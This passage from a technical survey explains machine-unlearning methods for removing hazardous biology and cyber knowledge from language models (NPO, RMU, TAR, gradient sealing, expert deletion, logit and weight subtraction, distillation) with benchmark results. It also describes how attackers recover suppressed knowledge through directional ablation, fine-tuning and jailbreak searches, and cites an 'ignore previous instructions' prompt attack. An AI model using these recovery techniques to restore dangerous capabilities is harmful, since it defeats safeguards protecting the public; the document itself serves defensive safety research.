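$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set $D_f$.

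Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa" 90% of the time. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to that token's logit is $1 - p$, so the gradient pushing the logit down starts at 0.1 and rises to 0.99 once the probability falls to 1%. Unlike in ordinary training, the gradient grows as the procedure succeeds, so it is largest for facts that the model has already stopped stating.

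Gradient ascent on the forget set changes weights that also produce all the model's other text, so the model soon writes gibberish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. The forget set adds to the damage because a document such as a virology paper consists largely of ordinary words, and gradient ascent makes those less likely too.

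Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set $D_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

According to *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a common variant replaces the retain term with the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

The retain term slows the damage but can't rule it out, because the loss on the retain set can't fall below zero, while the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. Lowering the probability of a one-word answer from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-20}$ improves the objective by 23, though no user would notice the difference. With $\lambda = 1$, that outweighs a rise in the retain loss from 2 to 11 per token, and 11 is roughly the loss of a model that guesses at random among 50,000 tokens.

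### NPO: a push that fades

NPO keeps the idea of lowering the probability of the forget set but stops pushing once it has worked. Zhang and colleagues derived it from preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse response. They treated the forget set as worse responses without better counterparts. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

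where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss can't fall below zero. With $\beta = 1$ it starts at 1.39, so 1.39 is the most that the objective can gain from forgetting an answer, however small its probability becomes.

The gradient of NPO is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each example:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

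At the start, the two probabilities are equal and $W = 1$. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ is about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than before. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Suppose gradient ascent lowers the natural logarithm of an answer's probability by 0.1 at every step. The logarithm falls by 100 after 1,000 steps and by 1,000 after 10,000 steps. If each step is multiplied by $W$ with $\beta = 1$, it falls by only about 5.3 and 7.6, respectively. The answer is then about 200 and 2,000 times less likely, which is enough. Zhang and colleagues prove the same pattern for the weights of a simple classifier. The distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

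"Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" tests its unlearning method, NPO, on TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Llama-2-7B-chat is trained on all the authors and then made to unlearn some of them. Because the authors are invented and the training is short, researchers can also train a model on only the remaining authors and compare the unlearned model with this ideal. A statistical test checks whether the two models respond differently to questions about the forgotten authors, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as successful forgetting.

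When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent performed best at the sixth training step and then deteriorated drastically. When it had to forget 10%, only NPO plus a retain loss passed the test while keeping most of the model's general ability. The resulting model answered questions about forgotten authors in fluent sentences with wrong details, as a model never trained on them might. Models trained to answer "I don't know" tended to give that answer to common-sense questions as well.

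The retain loss also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the fact. However, a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no difference, and one may still exist. TOFU also tests facts that a model learned recently from a few thousand short answers, whereas knowledge of virology comes from a huge number of overlapping texts.

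### RMU: scrambled activations

Li and colleagues published RMU together with the WMDP test. It leaves the output probabilities out of the loss altogether and works on the activations at one layer. Before training, the program draws a random vector $u$ of length 1 and keeps it fixed. The forget loss pulls the activations of every hazardous token towards a multiple of that vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u\big\rVert^2\right]$$

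$M_\theta(t)$ is the list of activations for token $t$ at the chosen layer, $L$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $c$ is a constant that makes the target much longer than normal activations. The retain loss has the same form, but its target is the original model's activations on harmless text.

If the forget loss reached zero, every token of every hazardous text would have identical activations at the chosen layer, so the later layers couldn't distinguish a question about one virus from a question about another. In practice the loss stays above zero, but the later layers receive large, unfamiliar activations that they can't process properly. The training changes only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it.

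For biology, the forget set was scientific papers related to the WMDP questions, not the questions themselves. The retain set was text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better with unrelated text because training on related texts brought back some of the knowledge it was meant to remove.

The 2024 results, in percent, with 25% as the chance level for all three tests:

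| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU removed between 82% and 89% of the biology score above chance and lowered the general knowledge score (MMLU) by one or two points. This was far better than the alternatives at the time. LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, reduced Zephyr-7B's biology score only to 59.5%, while its MMLU score fell to 44.7% and its conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00.

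The small loss on MMLU is an average over many subjects. Scores held up in college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the forget sets. The drop in virology is large enough that a medical student would notice it.

### The same methods on newer models

Jin, Ma and colleagues ran these methods on three open-weight models in October 2026 (*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*). They tuned each method separately and used the same forget and retain data for all. The table gives the biology results for two models. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that require a worked-out answer instead of a multiple-choice letter.

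| Method | Qwen3.5: WMDP | MMLU | GSM8K | Gemma 4: WMDP | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 82.4 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 71.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 22.9 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 81.0 | 81.2 | 74.7 | 28.6 | 70.7 | 40.5 |
| NPO | 76.4 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 65.0 | 69.2 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 44.1 | 82.4 | 84.7 | 29.2 | 70.0 | 68.4 |

Gradient ascent lowered the WMDP score to chance by destroying the model. Gradient difference removed almost no harmful knowledge from Qwen3.5. It lowered Gemma 4's WMDP score close to chance, but Gemma 4 also lost nearly half of its mathematics score. NPO avoided collapse, as designed, but left most of the biology knowledge in place. Only RMU removed much of the harmful knowledge from both models with moderate damage to their other abilities, and it still left Qwen3.5's WMDP score 19 points above chance.

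A developer who tests a model only on multiple-choice questions, such as those in MMLU, can miss severe damage. When gradient difference removed cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen3.5, the MMLU score fell only from 82.4% to 78.6%, but the score on school mathematics problems fell from 85.8% to zero.

Choosing when to stop the training is also hard. Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, tried to remove a skill instead of facts in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They used Perl programming as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, and the model had to stay good at Python and Bash. In one RMU run that changed every layer of Qwen3-8B, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell slowly from 94% to 46%, then dropped to 11% within six training steps.

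They tried to stop five such runs at a set level of Perl loss, but three damaged Bash too much before reaching it. After they added Bash to the retain set, all five new runs did the same. Changing a single layer was gentler, and all five runs reached the set level without damaging Bash too much. However, training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost skill. NPO didn't show the same sudden drops, but it had removed little of the skill when they measured it.

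Rounding can also weaken gentle edits. Training programs usually store each weight in 32 bits, while developers publish weights in a 16-bit format called bf16. Near a weight of 0.0123, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than half that disappears when the program saves the file. In early runs with gradient ascent plus a retain term and with a relative of NPO, the drop in the log-probability of Perl solutions was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the version in training. A follow-up test with four methods was inconclusive, but developers can easily avoid the risk by testing the exact file they will publish.

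### Refused, hidden or removed?

A low score on a test of harmful knowledge has three possible explanations, and the difference between them matters a great deal once the weights are public. The model may work out the answer but refuse to give it. It may have the knowledge in its weights but fail to use it because something disrupts the computation. Or the knowledge may be gone, leaving the model with no advantage over one that was never trained on the material.

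Ren and colleagues sort methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or suppress it. They class gradient ascent and NPO as removal, and RMU and refusal training as suppression. They add that many removal methods may in practice only suppress knowledge. In their view, data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. This makes sense for a hosted model, but an attacker who has the weights can search them for any knowledge that remains.

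Li and colleagues checked RMU for hidden knowledge with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's activations. After training on half of the WMDP questions, the probe did only slightly better than chance on the other half at every layer. They also ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts on one biology and one cybersecurity question. The search got answers from the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500. But they conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers.

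That suspicion was right, at least in part. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes a simple repair called directional ablation. If $h$ is a list of activations and $r$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the junk, the program replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot r)\,r$$

which deletes everything in that direction and leaves the rest. This restored most of the model's coherence on hazardous topics and a large part of its knowledge, without any training. Some knowledge stayed out of reach, so RMU seems to have a shallow effect, which floods the activations with junk, and a deeper one that remains after the junk is gone.

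The probe probably missed this because it can only detect what the activations contain at that moment. Knowledge stored in later layers doesn't show up there if the junk keeps those layers from using it. Proud and Fram tested for remaining knowledge in a different way. They applied RMU to geography facts and then measured how well the model ranked possible completions. In the deepest edits, accuracy on that test fell to between 47% and 60%. But when they asked about each candidate separately and compared the probabilities of "Yes", the model picked the true answer every time. The facts survived even though all of these edits did more side damage than the two researchers allowed.

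A similar experiment with refusals gave a less clear result. A model trained to refuse declined all 159 geography questions. When a much weaker model supplied a list of candidate answers that included the correct one, the refusing model picked it about 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. But over all 159 questions, its choices were no more accurate than the weaker model's majority answer, so an attacker would have gained nothing from the refusing model.

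These results suggest a series of tests. The table shows what to expect in each case.

| Test | Refused | Hidden | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | Refusal | Wrong answer or nonsense | Wrong answer |
| Multiple choice by highest logit | Correct | Near chance | Near chance |
| Other question formats, or directional ablation | Correct | Often correct | Near chance |
| Further training on unrelated text | Correct | Score recovers | Near chance |
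| Further training on the subject itself | Correct from the start | Learns faster than a model that never knew it | Learns as fast as a model that never knew it |

WMDP can distinguish refusal from hidden or removed knowledge, because it gives the model no chance to decline in words, but it can't distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. The last test is the most informative, and it needs a comparison model. Training on virology papers teaches virology to any model, so a rising score is evidence of hidden knowledge only if it rises faster than in a model that never had the knowledge. TOFU makes such a model easy to obtain. For real hazardous knowledge, the nearest equivalent is a model whose developer filtered the training data from the start.

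These tests can prove that knowledge is still in the weights but not that it is gone, since a format or attack that hasn't been tried might still elicit it.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack

The methods so far lower the score at the moment of release, and nothing in their losses refers to what happens afterwards. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, includes an attacker in the training. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, and then repeats the following:

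1. In an inner loop, the program makes copies of the model and fine-tunes each one on hazardous text, as an attacker would, for up to 64 steps in one published run.
2. It measures how well the attacked copies handle hazardous text.
3. In an outer loop, it changes the original weights so that the same attacks would have worked less well. A retain loss protects general ability.

In symbols, the outer loop looks for the weights that minimise

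$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss.

Computing an exact gradient would require tracing the effect of every weight through every step of the attack, which takes a lot of computation. TAR instead treats the change made by the attack as fixed. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.6, and the attacked copy would do worse on hazardous text if that weight were a little lower. TAR then lowers the original weight, on the assumption that the weight will also be lower after the next attack.

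The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which is highest when the model assigns every token the same probability. After enough training, this hindered the attacker throughout the attack. When they maximised the attacker's training loss instead, the model learned to make that loss explode during the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly.

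The table shows their results on Llama-3-8B before any attack, in percent. General knowledge is the score on MMLU without the subject in question.

| Subject removed | WMDP: original | RMU | TAR | General: original | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 28.1 | 67.3 | 65.8 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 28.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 23.6 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 60.7 |

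TAR brings WMDP scores about as close to chance as RMU does, but it removes far more general knowledge. For biology, the model loses 12.6 points, or 30% of its score above chance, compared with 1.5 points for RMU. However, TAR's WMDP scores stayed much lower than RMU's after the attacks tested.

Few developers would voluntarily give up that much ability, particularly when a competitor's model has no such safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues also designed the protection only for attackers who fine-tune for around 500 steps and spend a small fraction of what the model cost to train. They did not consider jailbreak prompts.

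### Gradient sealing: making the subject hard to learn

TAR has to run an attack for every update. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues try to get a similar effect with less computation by reducing the gradients that an attacker's fine-tuning would use. They point out that two models can give identical output but learn a subject at different speeds, so they aim to block future learning, including of things the model has never known.

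Models such as Llama and Qwen contain gates, small units that compute $\phi(u) = u/(1+e^{-u})$ from an input $u$. Fine-tuning changes the weights of a gate in proportion to the slope of this function. The slope is 0.5 at $u = 0$ but only about −0.03 at $u = -5$, so a gate whose input is strongly negative hardly learns. Gradient sealing uses this in three stages:

- The program fine-tunes a disposable copy on a sample of the forbidden subject and records which gates' inputs rise.
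- It selects the gates with the largest rises and discards the copy.
- It returns to the original weights and trains them to keep those gates' inputs on forbidden text below a negative threshold $\tau$.

The loss for the last stage is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seal}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,u - \tau)^2\big]$$

averaged over the selected gates and the tokens of the sample. It is zero once $u$ is below the threshold. The program adds it to a forget loss and a retain loss of the usual kind.

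The sealing was only partial. In Qwen3.5-2B, the average slope of the selected gates fell by about 24% on the developer's sample, 23% on the attacker's separate data and 11% on harmless text. The similar drops on the developer's and attacker's data are encouraging, because a developer can't know what data an attacker will use. But the gates kept about three quarters of their slope on both, so they can still be trained.

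Protection against new knowledge varied a lot between models. In one test, the attacker taught the model about TOFU authors it had never seen, using different facts from the developer's. The score is the share of the text about these authors that the attacker could extract from a model that kept at least 90% of its general ability. For Llama-3.2-1B, sealing lowered the score from 50% to 28%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 54% without sealing and 86% with it, and for Qwen3.5-9B it stayed at 98%.

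Sealing did about as well as RMU on hazardous knowledge that Zephyr-7B already had. After 125 steps of retraining, the biology scores were 34.1% and 34.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Sealing is promising because it deals with learning directly, but so far there is little evidence that it protects larger models.

### Removable experts: moving the knowledge, then deleting it

A developer could avoid much of the side damage by finding the part of the model that holds the harmful knowledge and deleting only that part. This doesn't work well if the knowledge isn't stored separately from other knowledge. Proud and Fram tested four methods for locating facts in a finished model, and none clearly beat an edit that didn't try to locate anything. One of the four methods lowered accuracy on film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it harmed neighbouring facts.

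Jin and colleagues move the knowledge first. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts. For every token, a router gives each expert a score and runs only the few with the highest scores. In Qwen3.5 these are 8 out of 256. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }K} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i$ is expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its share. An expert is a separate block of weights, so a developer can add one or delete one without rebuilding the rest.

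REX counts how often each expert runs on hazardous text and on general text. In each layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference, and these copies become the removable experts. It also scales down the originals so they compete less for hazardous tokens.

Training then continues on both hazardous and general text. Among the experts, hazardous text updates only the removable ones, and general text updates only the original ones. On general text, the program also sets the router's scores for the removable experts to minus infinity, the same method used to ban a token during decoding, so the original experts must process that text without them. Additional losses train the router to send hazardous tokens to the removable experts and other tokens elsewhere.

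Finally the developer deletes the removable experts and applies a light round of RMU to what is left. The biology results for Qwen3.5 show what each part contributes:

| Version of the model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| Experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| The same light RMU alone | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| Experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| Experts put back after RMU | 80.8 | 80.1 |

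Deleting the experts removed only about a third of the model's above-chance score, which means much of the knowledge remained elsewhere in the model. RMU alone lowered the score more, but it tends to hide knowledge. Combining the two lowered the score further than either did alone, and the combination resisted ordinary fine-tuning much better than RMU alone.

The experts do contain the relevant knowledge. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting them lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of other experts, chosen at random, lowered it only to 78.9%.

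Jin and colleagues report that deletion changes MMLU by less than 3 points when the model is compared with and without its removable experts, but the published version would score 5.2 points lower than the original Qwen3.5. Most of the loss on biology falls on ten neighbouring subjects in biology and health. In Intern-S2, the model scored 85.8% on those subjects after RMU alone and 68.2% after the full procedure, while its scores on all other subjects differed by only one point. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that deletion removes knowledge, whereas RMU only suppresses answers. If so, removing knowledge sacrifices more useful biology than suppressing answers does. Deletion can also weaken other skills. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 lowered its mathematics score from 71.4% to 53.6%.

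Unlike the other methods, REX leaves the developer with two models. The developer can publish the one without the removable experts and host the complete one for approved users, such as vaccine researchers. The removable experts need as much protection as any hosted model's weights, because anyone who obtained them could add them to the public model and restore the biology score from 32.4% to 80.8% without any training.

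## Can steering at decoding time be made permanent?

A developer can build steering into a model's weights by training the model to give the steered answers, or by applying the same subtraction to the weights. Whether this also removes the unwanted knowledge seems to depend mostly on which weights the training starts from.

### Unlearning that leaves the weights alone

Two methods from 2024 carry the name "unlearning" but work much like DExperts. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, steer a large model with two copies of a smaller one. They train one copy to forget and leave the other as it was. If $z$ stands for the large model's logits, $z'_o$ for those of the forgetful copy and $z_o$ for those of the untouched copy, the program samples from

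$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z'_o - z_o)\big)$$

This is the DExperts formula, with the copy trained to forget as the expert and the untouched copy as the anti-expert. The two copies start out identical, so their difference is zero at first. Training changes only the expert but uses the loss on the combined output, so the small model learns to correct the large one's output.

Huang and colleagues steered the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 with copies of the 7-billion version. The task was to forget 10 of the 200 invented authors in TOFU. They tuned each method to match a model retrained without those authors, so that only the side effects differed. The scores are the percentage of the correct answer's wording that the model reproduced. Both unlearning methods in the table use gradient ascent.

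| | Forgotten authors | Other invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.6 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Retrained without the 10 authors | 38.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Fine-tuning the large model | 38.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
| Offset unlearning | 38.6 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 |

Offset unlearning preserved much more of the model's knowledge about real authors than fine-tuning did. With both methods, the model lost about half of what it should have remembered about the other invented authors.

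The large model still contains the information that steering suppresses. Huang and colleagues show this by varying the control strength, $\alpha$, for a question about an invented author who writes about geology. At $\alpha = 1$, the system says the author writes about mythology. At 0.2 it gives the supposedly forgotten answer word for word, and at 5 it produces gibberish.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, turn the task around. Their method, unlearning from logit difference (ULD), trains an assistant model to remember the forget set and to know nothing else. If $z_a$ stands for the assistant's logits, the program samples from

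$$\mathrm{softmax}(z - \alpha\, z_a)$$

Suppose the text is "Isaac Newton was a famous" and the base model gives "physicist", "painter" and "singer" logits of 3, 1 and 0. The assistant, which was trained on text about Newton, gives them 3, 0 and 0. Subtracting the assistant's logits with $\alpha = 1$ lowers the probability of "physicist" from 84% to 21%. If the text is about Aristotle, the assistant should contain no information about him and gives every word the same logit. Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

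Reversing the goals avoids the main problem with gradient ascent, which is that its loss can fall without limit. The assistant learns the forget set by ordinary training, whose loss can't fall below zero, and it is trained to output a flat distribution on everything else, which also limits the loss. It doesn't need examples of everything the base model should keep, because it never learned those things well. The assistant consists of the first 8 of the base model's 32 layers plus fewer than 20 million new weights, and training it took less than a third as long as the best competing method.

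When the model had to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, ULD passed the statistical test for forgetting with a p-value of 0.48, compared with 0.29 for NPO plus a retain loss. ULD's overall score for remaining ability stayed at 0.62, while NPO's fell to 0.53. The claim that ULD loses no ability is slightly overstated, since its wording score on authors it should remember fell from 98.2 to 85.9. ULD also depends on paraphrased and deliberately wrong versions of the forget set. Without them, its p-value dropped to 0.0000001.

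Ren and colleagues class both methods as suppression because neither changes the base weights. A downloader can leave out the helper models, as with DExperts. If the developer publishes the whole ULD system, they also release the assistant, a small model trained specifically to remember the forget set, which is a particular problem when that set contains hazardous knowledge.

### Training on the steered answers

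The obvious way to make steering permanent is to compute the steered answers once and fine-tune the model to produce them by itself. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, did this with a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model before either of the logit methods appeared. They wanted to know what a model that had never read the Harry Potter books would predict for every token in them.

They first trained a copy of the model further on the books, which gave them something like an anti-expert. If $v$ stands for the original model's logits and $v^{+}$ for those of this "reinforced" copy, the steered logits are

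$$v_{\text{generic}} = v - \alpha\,\max(0,\; v^{+} - v)$$

with $\alpha = 5$. The formula lowers only the tokens that became more likely with extra reading.

This fails when the original model strongly predicts the correct answer. Suppose that after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model gives "Ron" a logit of 10 and "Hermione" 9, while the reinforced copy gives "Ron" 9.5 and "Hermione" 10.5. The formula then lowers "Hermione" to 1.5 and leaves "Ron" at 10, which makes the model even more likely to output "Ron", which is correct.

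Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a second step. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions from the books and suggest an ordinary replacement for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They ran the original model on the altered text and used its predictions as $v$ in the formula. The token with the highest score under the formula became the target at each position. The fine-tuning data paired the books' original wording with these generic targets, so the model learned to continue a passage about Harry as if he were any other person.

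About 150 training steps were enough, taking roughly one GPU-hour (an hour on one graphics processor), compared with 184,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the model. The model's score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its accuracy on common tests fell by up to about 2.6 points. Steering without replacing the names failed completely on simple prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends. Replacing the names without steering could reach the same familiarity score, but it damaged general ability more.

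The model still leaked some knowledge of the books. It listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and could complete a sentence with the insult "Mudblood". Eldan and Russinovich published the model so that others could look for more leaks. They also expected non-fiction to be harder to remove, because it has fewer distinctive names to replace. A virology textbook mostly conveys ideas, and it is unclear what a generic version of an idea would be.

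Later methods get the steered answers from different sources. *DUET* (2026) uses a prompt that makes the model behave as if it had forgotten something, then trains a model to behave that way without the prompt. On 500 questions about Harry Potter, telling the model to ignore previous instructions largely defeated the prompt but had little effect on the trained model. This test covers only attacks through prompts, so it doesn't show whether the training withstands users who can change the weights. *SHRED* (2026) trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the logits of unwanted tokens, and reports that the trained model resists brief fine-tuning on the forget set.

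### Subtracting weights instead of logits

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, skip the steered answers and do the subtraction on the weights. They fine-tune a copy of the model on toxic comments and call the change in its weights a task vector, $\tau = \theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta$. Then they move the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\tau = (1+\lambda)\,\theta - \lambda\,\theta_{\text{toxic}}$$

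If a weight is 2.0 in the original and 2.3 in the toxic copy, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ it becomes 1.85. The version of DExperts without an expert has the same form, with logits in place of weights:

$$z_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\, z^-$$

For a small enough change in the weights, the two are nearly the same operation. If the logits respond to $\tau$ in a straight line, then both formulas subtract $\lambda$ (or $\alpha$) times that response:

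$$z(\theta - \lambda\tau) \;\approx\; z(\theta) - \lambda\,\tau\cdot\nabla z \;\approx\; (1+\lambda)\,z(\theta) - \lambda\, z(\theta+\tau)$$

In real networks, logits are not a linear function of the weights, so subtracting logits and subtracting weights can give different results, especially when the toxic copy is far from the base model. For example, consider a base model with one weight $w = 1$ and one logit $z = w^2$, with $\lambda = 1$. If the toxic copy has $w = 1.01$, subtracting logits gives 0.9799 and subtracting weights gives 0.9801. If the toxic copy has $w = 1.5$, the results are −0.25 and 0.25. Subtracting weights also requires a toxic copy of the same shape as the base model, while DExperts can use a much smaller anti-expert.

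On GPT-2 Large, the subtraction lowered the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments was worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2, and gradient ascent made the model unusable. A random change of the same size did nothing, so the effect depends on the direction of the change. The edited model takes no more memory or time to run than the original, unlike one steered by DExperts.

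In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of subtraction on several models, limiting how much each could harm fluency. They also tested a third method, called UniDetox, in which they steered GPT-2 XL away from a toxic copy of itself, had it write text, and fine-tuned other models on that text. The same straight-line approximation explains why this might work. The steered model is more likely to write text whose training gradient points away from $\tau$, so fine-tuning on that text resembles subtracting the task vector.

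The table gives the toxicity probability for prompts about disabled people, a group that the toxic training data didn't cover.

| Base model | Unchanged | Logits subtracted | Weights subtracted | Trained on steered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

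Subtracting weights achieved little on three of the four models. It was also erratic, with $\lambda = 0.14$ raising perplexity to 26 on OPT but to 276 on Falcon. Training on steered text did best overall and, unlike DExperts, works even if the models divide text into different tokens. However, it made the models' text less varied and lowered their MMLU scores by 0.7 to 5.5 points.

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) also found that plain subtraction worked poorly on Llama-2-7B, and attributed this to the parts of the toxic task vector that other kinds of fine-tuning share. Removing the parts shared with seven unrelated fine-tuned models, including one trained on physics books, gave better results. The expert in DExperts serves much the same purpose.

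### Copying a suppressed model into fresh weights

Fine-tuning and weight subtraction both start from a model that has the unwanted knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether this is why unlearning is so easy to undo. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher.

For a fully controlled test, they trained their own small models. One, with 100 million weights, learned English and Korean, and the aim was to remove the Korean. They also trained an ideal comparison model on English only, then distilled it into two students, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both students learned to match the ideal model's outputs almost perfectly, in Korean as well as English.

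Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and kept the attacker's best result at each point. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly. The one that started from random weights took about as long to learn it as the ideal model did. They found the same pattern in a second experiment, where a model had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

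A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose a piece of knowledge affects the output through the product $a \times b$, with $a = 5$ and $b = 2$. Fine-tuning can remove that effect by moving $b$ to 0 while leaving $a$ at 5. An attacker's gradient on $b$ is proportional to $a$, so $b$ recovers quickly. A student that starts from random weights might end up with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$. Its output is the same, but the gradient on $b$ is fifty times smaller. The student is trained only to match the teacher's outputs, which it can do with a small $a$. In the old model, reducing $a$ would not lower the fine-tuning loss once the output is right.

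In practice nobody has the ideal model, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to produce the teacher. Their best method trained the bilingual model to give every token the same probability on Korean text. They then distilled this teacher into a randomly initialized student using the original training text. That text included plenty of Korean, but the teacher's predictions for it contained almost no information.

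With all three unlearning methods tested, the distilled model resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model it was distilled from. In some cases it did nearly as well as a model trained only on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU in the arithmetic experiment. The teacher there had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right, so its student couldn't be expected to do better.

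### What the copy costs

Plain distillation took as many training steps as the original pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which starts the student from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ here is the amount of damage, not a control strength. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is the suppressed model, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is entirely random. More damage slows relearning, but repair then takes more computation. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the student recovered after training on about 35% of the original data in the language experiment and 20% in arithmetic. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation.

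The 60–80% figure counts only training steps and leaves out the computation needed to run the teacher. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model forwards takes about a third of the computation of a full training step. Including a teacher of the same size raises the figure to roughly 80–107%, which leaves little or no saving. The stronger argument for UNDO is that the developer has to label less than 0.01% of the training data, while filtering requires sorting all of it.

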